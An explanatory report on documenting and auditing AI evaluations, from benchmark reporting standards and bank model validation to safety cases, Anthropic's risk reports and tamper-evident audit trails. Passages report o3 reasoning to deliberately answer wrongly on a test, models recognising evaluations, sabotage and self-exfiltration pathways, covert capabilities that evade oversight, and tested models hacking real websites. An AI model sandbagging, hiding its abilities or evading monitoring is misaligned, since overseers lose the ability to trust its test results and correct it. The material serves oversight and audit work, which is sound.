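*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is more demanding but narrower, with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. Among other things, the developer must give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, and whether it compared an automated grader with human graders or other automated ones. It must also explain what score would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. Meeting the minimum standard for a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller standard earns one. The information must be in a single document, so a developer gets no credit for details published elsewhere. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a clear account of a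 poor test could get full marks.

Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and eight were met in full. Individual tests met fewer, with the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report meeting 11 of 23 criteria at least partly and the best-documented in the Gemini report meeting 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete result that would have disproved its conclusions. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison reflects their practices at the time, and newer reports may do better.

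In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built software that collects published results from many sources and marks what is missing, without requiring developers to fill in anything. They applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed for a basic rerun, such as the temperature (how random the sampling is) or the maximum output length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The developers' entries included none of these settings, and the outsiders' included 16.6% of them on average. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

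These figures describe a database assembled largely from leaderboards and other collections, so some of the missing settings may exist in documents the software didn't read. *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, treats an undisclosed detail as a claim the developer chose not to make. That seems to assume the data is more complete than it is and to judge developers too harshly. A missing temperature setting may well be an oversight, and an auditor should ask for it before drawing conclusions from its absence.

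The US government has also drafted voluntary guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers how to set objectives and choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. The International Network was still citing the initial draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that evaluators should make reliability an objective with the same priority as accuracy. There appears to be no published study of how many evaluators follow the draft.

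Preregistration means committing to the method of a study before collecting the data. For AI tests, the International Network describes it as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before the evaluator starts work with the model. In the example above, the developer would commit in advance to the 15% threshold, the 200 tasks, the number of attempts and the treatment of crashes, so it could not later choose whichever treatment of crashes kept the score under the threshold. STREAM gives full credit for a threshold only if the report states whether the developer set it before or after the run. Developers seem to use preregistration rarely, if at all. Reuel and colleagues' collection of 635 benchmarks has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it was empty for all of them. A developer could also run the test privately first and then register a plan that suits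 the result. An outside party can confirm the date of the plan, but only a complete set of logs would rule out an earlier run.

### Leaked questions and hazardous transcripts

If a developer publishes its test questions, later models may train on them and score higher than they would on unseen questions. An evaluation log contains the questions, so sharing it creates the same risk. Developers usually keep the test private to avoid this, but outsiders then have trouble judging it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example. Reed and colleagues point out that readers therefore couldn't tell whether the questions called for simple recall or for planning. STREAM's compromise is to publish one question with a sample answer and state whether the question is typical. An independent body could also hold the questions.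 PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text.

Agents can also find the answers during the test. Evaluators can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it, and search the transcripts for cheating. CAISI, the NIST centre that tests AI models, recommends AI tools for this search in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. It has used them to find and fix cheating in its own tests.

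Transcripts can contain hazardous material if the model answered dangerous questions well, and personal information if the developer built the test from real conversations. Invented conversations avoid the privacy problem but are somewhat less realistic. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators document their methods openly but withhold whatever could enable misuse or spoil the test. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details from the public report if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the report. But nobody can check the grade for a laboratory protocol if the steps are blacked out, so the developer has to keep the complete transcript and let someone outside the company read it.

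### Mistakes by model graders

When a question has no single correct answer, developers often use another language model as the grader. The International Network wants evaluators to check this grader against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. It also suggests using several graders or scoring guides and measuring how often they agree. Graders that share a bias can agree and still be wrong, so the human sample is the more important check. Rule-based graders are more consistent, but they can reject a correct answer because of its format.

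Kirgis and colleagues want the log to contain the grader's input, scoring guide and decision, not just the final grade. With these, an auditor can tell whether the grader misread the answer or the scoring guide was wrong. The test itself may also be flawed. They examined transcripts from τ-Bench Airline, in which agents deal with simulated airline customers, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had made the benchmark understate leading agents' performance by nearly 50% on a strict measure that counts a task as solved only if all five attempts succeed. A better grader would not have fixed all of these problems, because the simulated customers also made mistakes.

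### Models that recognise a test

A record can be complete and accurate and still describe behaviour that occurs only in tests. The International Network warns that a model's behaviour may change when the input contains cues that suggest an evaluation, and real users are unlikely to provide those cues. The model might behave better than usual because it is being observed, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In one log that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would be penalised, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case it considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as it would have been if it had never considered this.

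Developers can keep the model's written reasoning in the transcript, search it for remarks about being tested, and report how often they occur. UK AISI's *Analysis* lists evaluation awareness among the things that Inspect's scanning tools can look for. If the scanner is a language model, developers need to check its results against human readers' judgments, as they would a grader's. The International Network cautions that the absence of such remarks doesn't rule out awareness, and describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

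Evaluators can also make tests more like ordinary use, with realistic prompts and tasks. This removes some of the cues that a model is being tested, but evaluators can't be sure they have removed them all. If a developer claims that its model never attempted sabotage in 1,000 simulated office tasks, the transcripts can support that claim. The auditor would need evidence from outside the test, such as monitoring of the model in use, to extend the claim to real offices.

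## Validation reports and safety arguments

An evaluation record can show that a model scored 14% on a test, but not whether 14% is low enough for what the developer plans to do with the model. Validation addresses that question, and the conclusion of a validation report can be wrong even when every number in the report is right.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) invent a company that wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras in its photo booths. Suppose the detector correctly sorts 98% of test photographs into smiling and not smiling. The booth could still fail some customers, because it is supposed to take a picture when the customer is ready, and not everyone smiles for photographs. Raji and colleagues mention people with autism, people with other cultural norms about smiling, and people who want a different sort of picture. Even a perfect detector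 would not trigger the camera for these customers if they didn't smile. No benchmark of smile detection would reveal this problem, but a validator could find it by asking who will use the booth. One suggested remedy is to leave the model unchanged and turn off the automatic trigger unless the customer chooses it.

### How banks validate models

Banks have the oldest well-developed practice of validating models, because they use models to decide who gets a loan, what an investment is worth and how much capital to hold. In the US, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out their expectations in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7. They defined validation as verifying that models perform as expected, in line with their design objectives and business uses. A model that contains errors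 can do harm, but the agencies warned that a sound model can too if a bank misuses it, for instance by applying it to a new product.

Under SR 11-7, validation had three core elements, the first of which was conceptual soundness. Reviewers examine the model's design, its assumptions and the evidence for them, and check whether the data are representative of the bank's customers. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply, and try extreme values to find where the model becomes unreliable. A model of loan defaults built on data from an economic boom might pass every accuracy test and still fail this review.

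Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank puts the model to use. Staff check that the data feeds and code still work as designed, that only approved people can change the code, and that the system logs every change. They compare the model's output with that of other models. They also track overrides, cases in which an expert ignores or alters the model's output. If overrides are frequent, or regularly improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

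In outcomes analysis, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, uses a period that played no part in building the model. For example, a bank's value-at-risk model might give a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, or two or three days in a 250-day year. If the model were right and the days independent, ten or more such losses would occur in about one year in 4,000, so a bank that saw ten should look for a fault. The agencies also wanted banks to check whether the losses came in clusters, which a simple count would miss.

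The agencies wanted every model to face "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. Validators were generally supposed to be people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and made further checks. Objections from users could not replace validation, since users are less likely to question a result that favours them. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to forbid the model's use or allow it only under tight constraints. The agencies judged independence by actions and outcomes as well as by reporting lines. An outside auditor can do the same by asking for cases in which validation led the company to change or reject a model.

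An AI developer could adopt most of this, but outcomes analysis would be difficult for the gravest risks. A bank can compare its forecasts with many past loans, but nobody can back-test a claim that a model won't contribute to a catastrophe. For long-horizon forecasts, the agencies recommended early-warning measures alongside back-testing, and near misses could provide early warnings in AI. Even so, the developer's argument has to rely much more than a bank's on conceptual soundness, which is largely a matter of judgement.

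### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), cites supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling over the past fifteen years.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three kinds of analysis but is less strict. In 2011 the agencies asked banks to review each model at least once a year, but now they let each bank decide how often. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also say that a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

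SR 26-2 applies to AI models such as a conventional machine-learning credit score, but not to generative or agentic AI. The banking agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose controls through its own risk management. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to ask soon for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, the consultancy CRA still described this request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. A frontier developer can use the banks' methods, but an auditor can't cite SR 26-2 as a standard that a language model has to meet.

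### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed a method for a company's own audit team to use before a product launch. They named it SMACTR after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Every stage produces documents, as the table shows.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the purpose of the system and who might suffer from it | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment |
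| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview staff and begin listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; overview of the system; interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | Checklist of documents; model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks | Results of adversarial tests; chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
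| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and agree what to fix | Final risk analysis; mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

The list of possible failures comes from safety engineering, where it is called Failure Modes and Effects Analysis. The auditors use it to decide what to test. In the photo booth example, scoping identifies few harms beyond inconvenience. During mapping, when the auditors begin the list, they first consider people who don't smile. The datasheet then shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. In testing, the smile detector works less well for some under-represented groups. During reflection, the company could decide to retrain the model on more varied faces and make the smile trigger optional before going ahead.

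The second invented client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. Raji and colleagues expect that the audit might lead the company to postpone or cancel the project. A test score alone could not support that decision, which depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

The design history file is probably the most useful document for an external auditor who arrives later. The idea comes from medical devices, whose makers must keep evidence that they followed set procedures at each stage of design. The AI version would collect the documents from all five stages, so that someone could reconstruct the main decisions and the reasons for them. If documents are missing, the auditors may ask the product team to write them afterwards, and can require it, or may write them themselves. An external auditor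 should treat documents written afterwards as weaker evidence than records made at the time.

Because both clients are imaginary, the paper doesn't establish that the method catches faults in practice. It also leaves open the difficult question of how small a classifier's performance gap between groups must be before the company can call the product acceptable. Safety engineers usually set a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, and Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop similar thresholds for ethical risks.

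In later work, Gomez and colleagues adapt internal audit to frontier companies, where a fault may lie outside the model, by dividing it into three levels. At the model level, auditors ask whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour. At the system level, they examine access controls, monitoring and incident response, and at the governance level, they ask whether the right people made the release decision with the right information. Checking only one level can mislead. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, so it might have passed an audit of its governance documents even though it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

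Gomez and colleagues also consider who should do the work. Employees know the systems and can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but outsiders may not trust them to assess their own company's work. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may not know how the company works, and it may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They also say that safety staff who move into audit should wait before reviewing controls they recently helped design. These are proposals, and the paper does not report on an internal audit function that a frontier company has tried.

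### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them. The author states a top claim, divides it into sub-claims that together support it, and gives evidence for each. The author should also state any assumptions that the argument depends on. The following invented case concerns a chatbot whose model could give dangerous help with biology:

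- Top claim: public access to the chatbot adds very little to the risk of a biological attack.
  - Sub-claim A: filters block almost all dangerous requests.
    - Evidence: testers sent 2,000 dangerous requests, and the filters blocked 1,980.
  - Sub-claim B: staff stop persistent users before they get much help.
    - Evidence: in 50 drills, alerts from the filters led staff to close the tester's account within an hour 46 times.
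  - Critical assumption behind A and B: all traffic passes through the filters.

While the assumption holds, about 1% of dangerous requests get through, or 100 in every 10,000. Suppose that 5% of traffic takes a route with no filters. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across all traffic, the 500 on that route get through, along with 1% of the other 9,500, for a total of 595, almost six times as many as before. Sub-claim B fails for the same 500 requests, because without filters there are no alerts and staff don't know whom to stop. An attacker who discovered the route could send every request that way.

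All the evidence in the safety case would still be accurate, since the filters did block 1,980 of the 2,000 test requests. An auditor who checked only the test logs would find nothing wrong. Testing the assumption would require records of how the company routes its traffic, and an auditor should ask for these as early as the test results.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably less than the number of chats suggests. But a safety case that assumed the filters covered all use would have been wrong for those eleven months.

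Assumptions about safeguards are becoming more important. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers have often justified releasing a model by arguing that it lacked dangerous abilities. As models cross thresholds for those abilities, developers can no longer make this argument, and their safety arguments depend more on filters, monitoring and security.

### Risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases. A system card mostly reports test results, whereas in a risk report the company argues that the risk is at a particular level, sometimes across several models, including unreleased ones. The first, a trial, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of models acting autonomously against their developers' intentions in ways that substantially contribute to a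 later catastrophe. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI write a comparable document, the model report.

The format has varied since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) divides its argument on sabotage into numbered claims. So does Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It starts from experience with earlier models, then covers the tests of Opus 4.6, and then defends the test results by arguing that the model could not have undermined the tests. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview arranges its material by type of evidence, such as monitoring during training.

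The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers events up to July 15. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it claim by claim. It deals with three threats: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. For misalignment, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, among them sabotage of safety research, a model copying itself out of the company's control, and interference in government decisions. It then separates misalignment it knows about from two unknown kinds, one that appears across many situations and one that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind, the expected harm is a product of three factors:

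expected harm = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Most of the eight numbered claims are arguments that one or more of these factors is small. Claims 2 to 4 concern how likely and how harmful each kind of misalignment is, and Claims 5 and 6 concern whether Anthropic would stop the harm in time. Claim 7 is that Anthropic's list of pathways is good enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The argument about the eight pathways points to a very low risk, but Anthropic rates the risk as low rather than very low to allow for uncertainty.

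In Claim 1, the critical assumption, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against oversight without leaving signs the company would detect. Much of the rest of the argument relies on Anthropic not having seen severe misalignment, which is good evidence only if the company would have noticed any that existed. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

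A safety argument that multiplies several small factors can greatly underestimate the risk if those factors depend on the same assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that severe misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and that safeguards would miss 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of the full catastrophe. Both figures depend on the assumption that the models can't hide what they do. If they can, the company's failure to find misalignment is much weaker evidence that there is none, and the safeguards are less likely to work. The first figure might rise to 10% and the second to 90%, which would make the expected harm 9% of the full catastrophe, or 90 times as high.

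The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models did badly in tests of hidden reasoning and of concealing their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise a test and hide those abilities.

### Whether the authors start from the conclusion

A developer that writes its own risk report usually wants to release the model or keep using it, so readers may suspect the developer of choosing the conclusion first. Raji and colleagues warned that internal audits could become a way to manage a company's reputation. Mowshowitz complains that in August Anthropic conceded versions of several objections but left its conclusions unchanged. Mowshowitz also doubts that the eight pathways can stand in for every other danger, because Anthropic chose them and prepared an answer to each, and it would have no answer ready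 for a danger it had not foreseen.

There is also some evidence against Anthropic's confidence that it would notice misbehaviour. Mowshowitz reports that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during testing, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

An author's motive doesn't make an argument wrong, and an argument made of numbered claims is easier to attack than a general assurance. Mowshowitz was able to accept Claim 1, reject Claims 6 and 7, and give reasons for each. Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming information it did not have to publish. Still, the developer chooses what goes into the argument, and three main methods can limit the developer's influence over the result.

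Authors can state in advance what would prove them wrong. In the chatbot example, the developer could promise to suspend access if more than 0.1% of traffic bypassed the filters in any week. Anthropic's statement about Claim 1 is useful but less exact, because Anthropic explains what would fail if the claim were false but not what result would show that it is false. A promise is also worth little if the developer can revise it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has changed the wording of its risk thresholds, and Mowshowitz expects that a leading developer whose model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

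A separate internal reviewer can challenge the argument before publication. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, two Anthropic employees who did not write the pilot report, reviewed it. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team could read the passages withheld from the public and comment on whether they should have been withheld, and the company edited the report in response to reviews (Anthropic, 2025). Such reviewers have the competence that the bank supervisors' standard requires, but they share some of their employer's interests. Their influence is easier to test, because an auditor can compare the draft with the final version and ask whether a review has ever delayed a release. The August report also contains a review by Claude, which raised a concern, shared by Mowshowitz, about the argument. Such a review may help find weak points, but a model trained by the company is not an independent reviewer.

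Outside reviewers have less at stake in the release, though they depend on the developer for much of their evidence. METR reviewed the pilot report and could read all the withheld text. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so by publication. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February report and finds that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The reviewers did not have to show that the risk was high, because the question was whether Anthropic's evidence justified its claim.

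## Audit trails

An evaluation record describes a single test, while an audit trail shows when that test happened relative to other events and who was responsible for each step. A developer could keep excellent records of ten tests and still be unable to show which of them it ran before deciding to release the model, or who made that decision.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to decisions by named people. It contrasts trails with documents that developers already have, such as model cards, which describe a model at one moment. Experiment trackers, which engineers use to log training runs, keep detailed settings and scores but often omit who approved a change and why, so investigators have to piece that together from configuration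 files, tickets and emails.

### What the trail should contain

Gomez and colleagues include a table of the evidence that an auditor would need for reasonable assurance, with an example check for each item. They use "audit trail" narrowly, for logs of a system in use, and list most other records separately. The following list combines their checks with the events that Ojewale and colleagues want developers to record:

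- Data changes: the sources, licences, filtering rules and resulting dataset version. These records are called data lineage. With them, an auditor can trace a worrying output back to its source and ask why the filters let it through.
- Training runs: the dataset, code version, settings and any human feedback. An auditor can search the code history for changes that nobody authorised.
- Checkpoints: a hash, or checksum, of the weight files. An auditor can use it to compare the tested weights with those on sale.
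- Tests, including abandoned ones. The example events that Ojewale and colleagues give include a start entry for fine-tuning but only a single entry for an evaluation. Separate entries for the start and end of each test are safer, because a run that staff stopped halfway would then leave a start without an end.
- Changes to safeguards and the rest of the configuration.
- Release approvals: who decided, for what use and on what conditions. An auditor can compare these with committee minutes to see whether a release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns.
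- Exceptions: permission to depart from a rule for a limited time or purpose.
- Incidents and near misses: who dealt with each one and what the company changed afterwards.

### Following one release

The table shows an audit trail for an invented release. It uses the hacking test from the earlier example, in which the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that passed 15% of the tasks.

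| Date | Entry | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The head of data approves dataset version 7 but exempts one source from the licence check | What went into the model, and who allowed the exception |
| 9 March | A training run starts on dataset version 7 | Whether the run used the approved data |
| 2 April | The run ends and saves a checkpoint, with its hash | Which weights the run produced |
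| 6 April | The hacking test starts, and an engineer stops it the next day | Whether the developer abandoned a test |
| 8 April | The hacking test starts again and ends with 24 passes in 200 tasks | Which run produced the published score |
| 10 April | A test of filter version 2 ends | Which safeguards the developer tested |
| 14 April | An engineer installs filter version 3 | What changed after the tests |
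| 16 April | The safety committee approves the release, citing the results of 8 and 10 April | Who decided, and on what evidence |
| 20 April | The checkpoint goes on sale with filter version 3, and the entry repeats its hash | Whether customers get the weights that the developer tested |

An auditor could establish from this trail that the committee had both results when it decided, which a model card published afterwards can't show. The matching hashes indicate that the weights didn't change between 2 and 20 April. The auditor would still have two problems to pursue. The engineer may have stopped the first hacking test because of a crash or because the score was heading over 15%, and the auditor could find out which only from the log of that run. The committee also relied on a test of filter version 2, although customers got version 3, and the auditor would have to judge separately whether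 that change called for a new test.

The trail is useful here because each entry names the items it depends on. If the last entry had left out the filter version, the auditor could not have compared the tested filter with the one on sale. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if a log lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the company followed the rule, however many events the log contains.

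### How a hash chain exposes changes

Anyone who can edit the trail could delete an abandoned test or backdate a filter change. A hash chain can make such edits detectable, but it doesn't prevent them.

Most of these systems use a standard hash function called SHA-256. The same contents always give the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. The chain works as follows:

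1. The software takes the new entry together with the hash of the previous entry, and computes a new hash from both.
2. It stores the new hash with the entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software that Ojewale and colleagues wrote uses the word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.
3. To check the trail, an auditor repeats the calculations from the first entry onwards and compares the results with the stored hashes.

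Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 100. Suppose the hacking test really ended with 34 passes, or 17%, which is over the threshold.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test starts with 200 tasks | 37 × 100 + 200 = 3,900 | 900 |
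| 2. Test ends with 34 passes | 37 × 900 + 34 = 33,334 | 334 |
| 3. Committee approves release on the 16th | 37 × 334 + 16 = 12,374 | 374 |

Later, someone at the company changes 34 to 24. The second calculation now gives 324, which doesn't match the stored 334. The forger can replace 334 with 324, but then the third calculation gives 37 × 324 + 16 = 12,004, whose last three digits, 004, don't match the stored 374. In a trail with 10,000 later entries, the forger would have to replace all their hashes.

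A computer can do this in seconds. Once the forger has changed the last hash to 004, the whole chain is consistent again, and an auditor who sees only this version will find nothing wrong. The company therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider for safekeeping. If an outsider has held 374 since 16 April, the forged chain's last hash will not match it. With the toy rule, the forger could get back to 374 by changing the 16 in the third entry to 386, but SHA-256 makes finding such a change infeasible.

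Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested a chain by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting entries at random. The software detected all 2,000 changes, as the mathematics implies it should, but Nakrani acknowledges that it would not detect a forger who controlled the storage and recalculated the whole chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) found that a plain chain also missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry depended on it. The一chain missed every fork too, in which a company keeps two versions of its history and shows them to different auditors. Each version is internally consistent, so an auditor can detect the fork only by comparing the two or by checking them against a hash held elsewhere.

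Digital signatures don't remove the need for an outside party. Nian and colleagues rank log protection from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. A signature lets others verify who produced an entry, but a company that holds its own signing key can rewrite its chain and sign it again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly objects that readers of an append-only log kept within the operator's own systems still have to trust the operator.

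### Where to lodge the hash, and what it costs

The outsider could be the auditor, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues built a system that uses a blockchain, but they accept that a timestamping service or public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. They think a blockchain is worth its cost when the parties can't agree in advance on anyone to trust. For a release trail with a few dozen entries a day, a daily email to the auditor would probably be enough.

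The outsider receives only the hash, so lodging it doesn't disclose the contents of the trail. When the company lodges a hash matters more than how, because the hash protects only entries that already exist. An auditor who arrives in December can't get this protection for April's tests unless the company was already lodging hashes in April. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that lodging a hash after every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Lodging one after every 1,000 events would cost 23 cents for the same number, but at one event a second it would leave up to about 17 minutes of entries unprotected. A company could also delay lodging on purpose, so someone has to watch for gaps.

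Recording also takes little time and storage. Most measurements come from agents, which produce far more events than a release process does. Nakrani's software took about 22 microseconds to record an event and 1.21 seconds to check a chain of 100,000. The system by Bindschaedler and colleagues took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action against a policy before allowing it, much less than the second or more a model typically takes to respond.

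These measurements come from prototypes, mostly running artificial workloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed records of real coding agents, but those contained only 38 events. Ojewale and colleagues released software that records training events automatically and prompts staff to enter approvals and exceptions, but did not measure its overhead. None of these projects tested a trail on a frontier developer's releases, where persuading several teams to record their decisions promptly may be a much larger burden than the computing. Nian and colleagues surveyed earlier approaches to overseeing agents, and only two of these alternatives protected their records against undetected changes.

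### Signed models and provenance

A developer can protect the model in a similar way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file in a model, including its weights and configuration files, with a hash for each. The developer signs the whole list with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the list and that the files match it.

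A dishonest employee with access to a company's signing key could sign an unauthorised model. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, addresses this with a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model and is tied to the identity of the training job or developer. Sigstore records each signature in a public log, so the company can notice any it didn't authorise.

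A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model passed its tests or that a company's servers are running the signed files. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that operators have to check signatures manually when they download models to their servers. A substitute model's behaviour may not reveal the substitution either. In a simulation for *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), researchers replaced an agent's approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the job. The substitution succeeded in every trial without a check, but software that compared the running model with the approved one stopped it every time. That check can still fail if the machine reporting which model is running has been compromised.

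Hashes can also differ for innocent reasons. Users often run quantized models, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory, so the hash of a quantized copy won't match that of the signed original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular collections of such copies on Hugging Face. None recorded the compiler, hardware and arithmetic settings used for the conversion, partly because the file format has no field for them. Four collections had better documentation, but the published information wasn't enough to exactly reproduce any of their files in one common format. After supplying two missing details, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files they were trying to match. If a developer quantizes a model between testing and release, the trail should therefore record the conversion in enough detail for someone to repeat it.

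Provenance records cover the steps that produced a model as well as the finished model. In *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), the record of each step contains hashes of its input and output files and of the records for its inputs. An auditor can trace the deployed model back through evaluation and training to the data. Atlas runs each step on processors that isolate the work and sign a statement of which software ran, so the evidence doesn't depend entirely on the operator's word. In preliminary tests on models far smaller than frontier ones, this added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for the graphics processors used in large-scale training is incomplete.

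### False and missing entries

An intact chain whose last hash matches the one the company lodged shows that nobody has changed the entries since then, but the entries may have been false when staff wrote them. If an engineer had entered 24 passes on 8 April when the test log showed 34, the chain would have preserved the false figure. An auditor could find the error by comparing the trail with the log. Approvals are harder to check, because an entry can show that someone clicked "approve" from a manager's account, but not what the manager had read or understood.

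The company may also never have logged an event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails, while the company's mail server recorded four. The paper also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log revealed none of them, but a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

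Zhao and colleagues prove that this limit is unavoidable when all the evidence comes from the party under audit. Suppose the company claims that every release had prior approval. If it left an unapproved release out of the trail, its records would look the same as if that release had never happened, so no analysis of them could justify accepting the claim. However, one genuine release without an approval would disprove the claim, provided that the record of approvals is complete.

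An auditor can look for missing tests by comparing the company's audit trail with a record the company doesn't write, such as a cloud provider's list of computing jobs. If the trail shows 12 runs of a hacking test and the provider lists 19 similar jobs, the auditor can ask about the other seven. The comparison is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because it then writes both records. A short test on a shared machine also might not appear as a separate job. Proving that a particular test ran is a further problem.

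### Long retention and privacy

An auditor wants a trail that goes back years and that nobody can delete from, but privacy law may require some data to be deleted. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and Gomez and colleagues include a check that the developer did so on time. They also give an invented audit finding in which the company deleted data too soon, purging key parts of its incident logs on the normal schedule before anyone investigated. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days.

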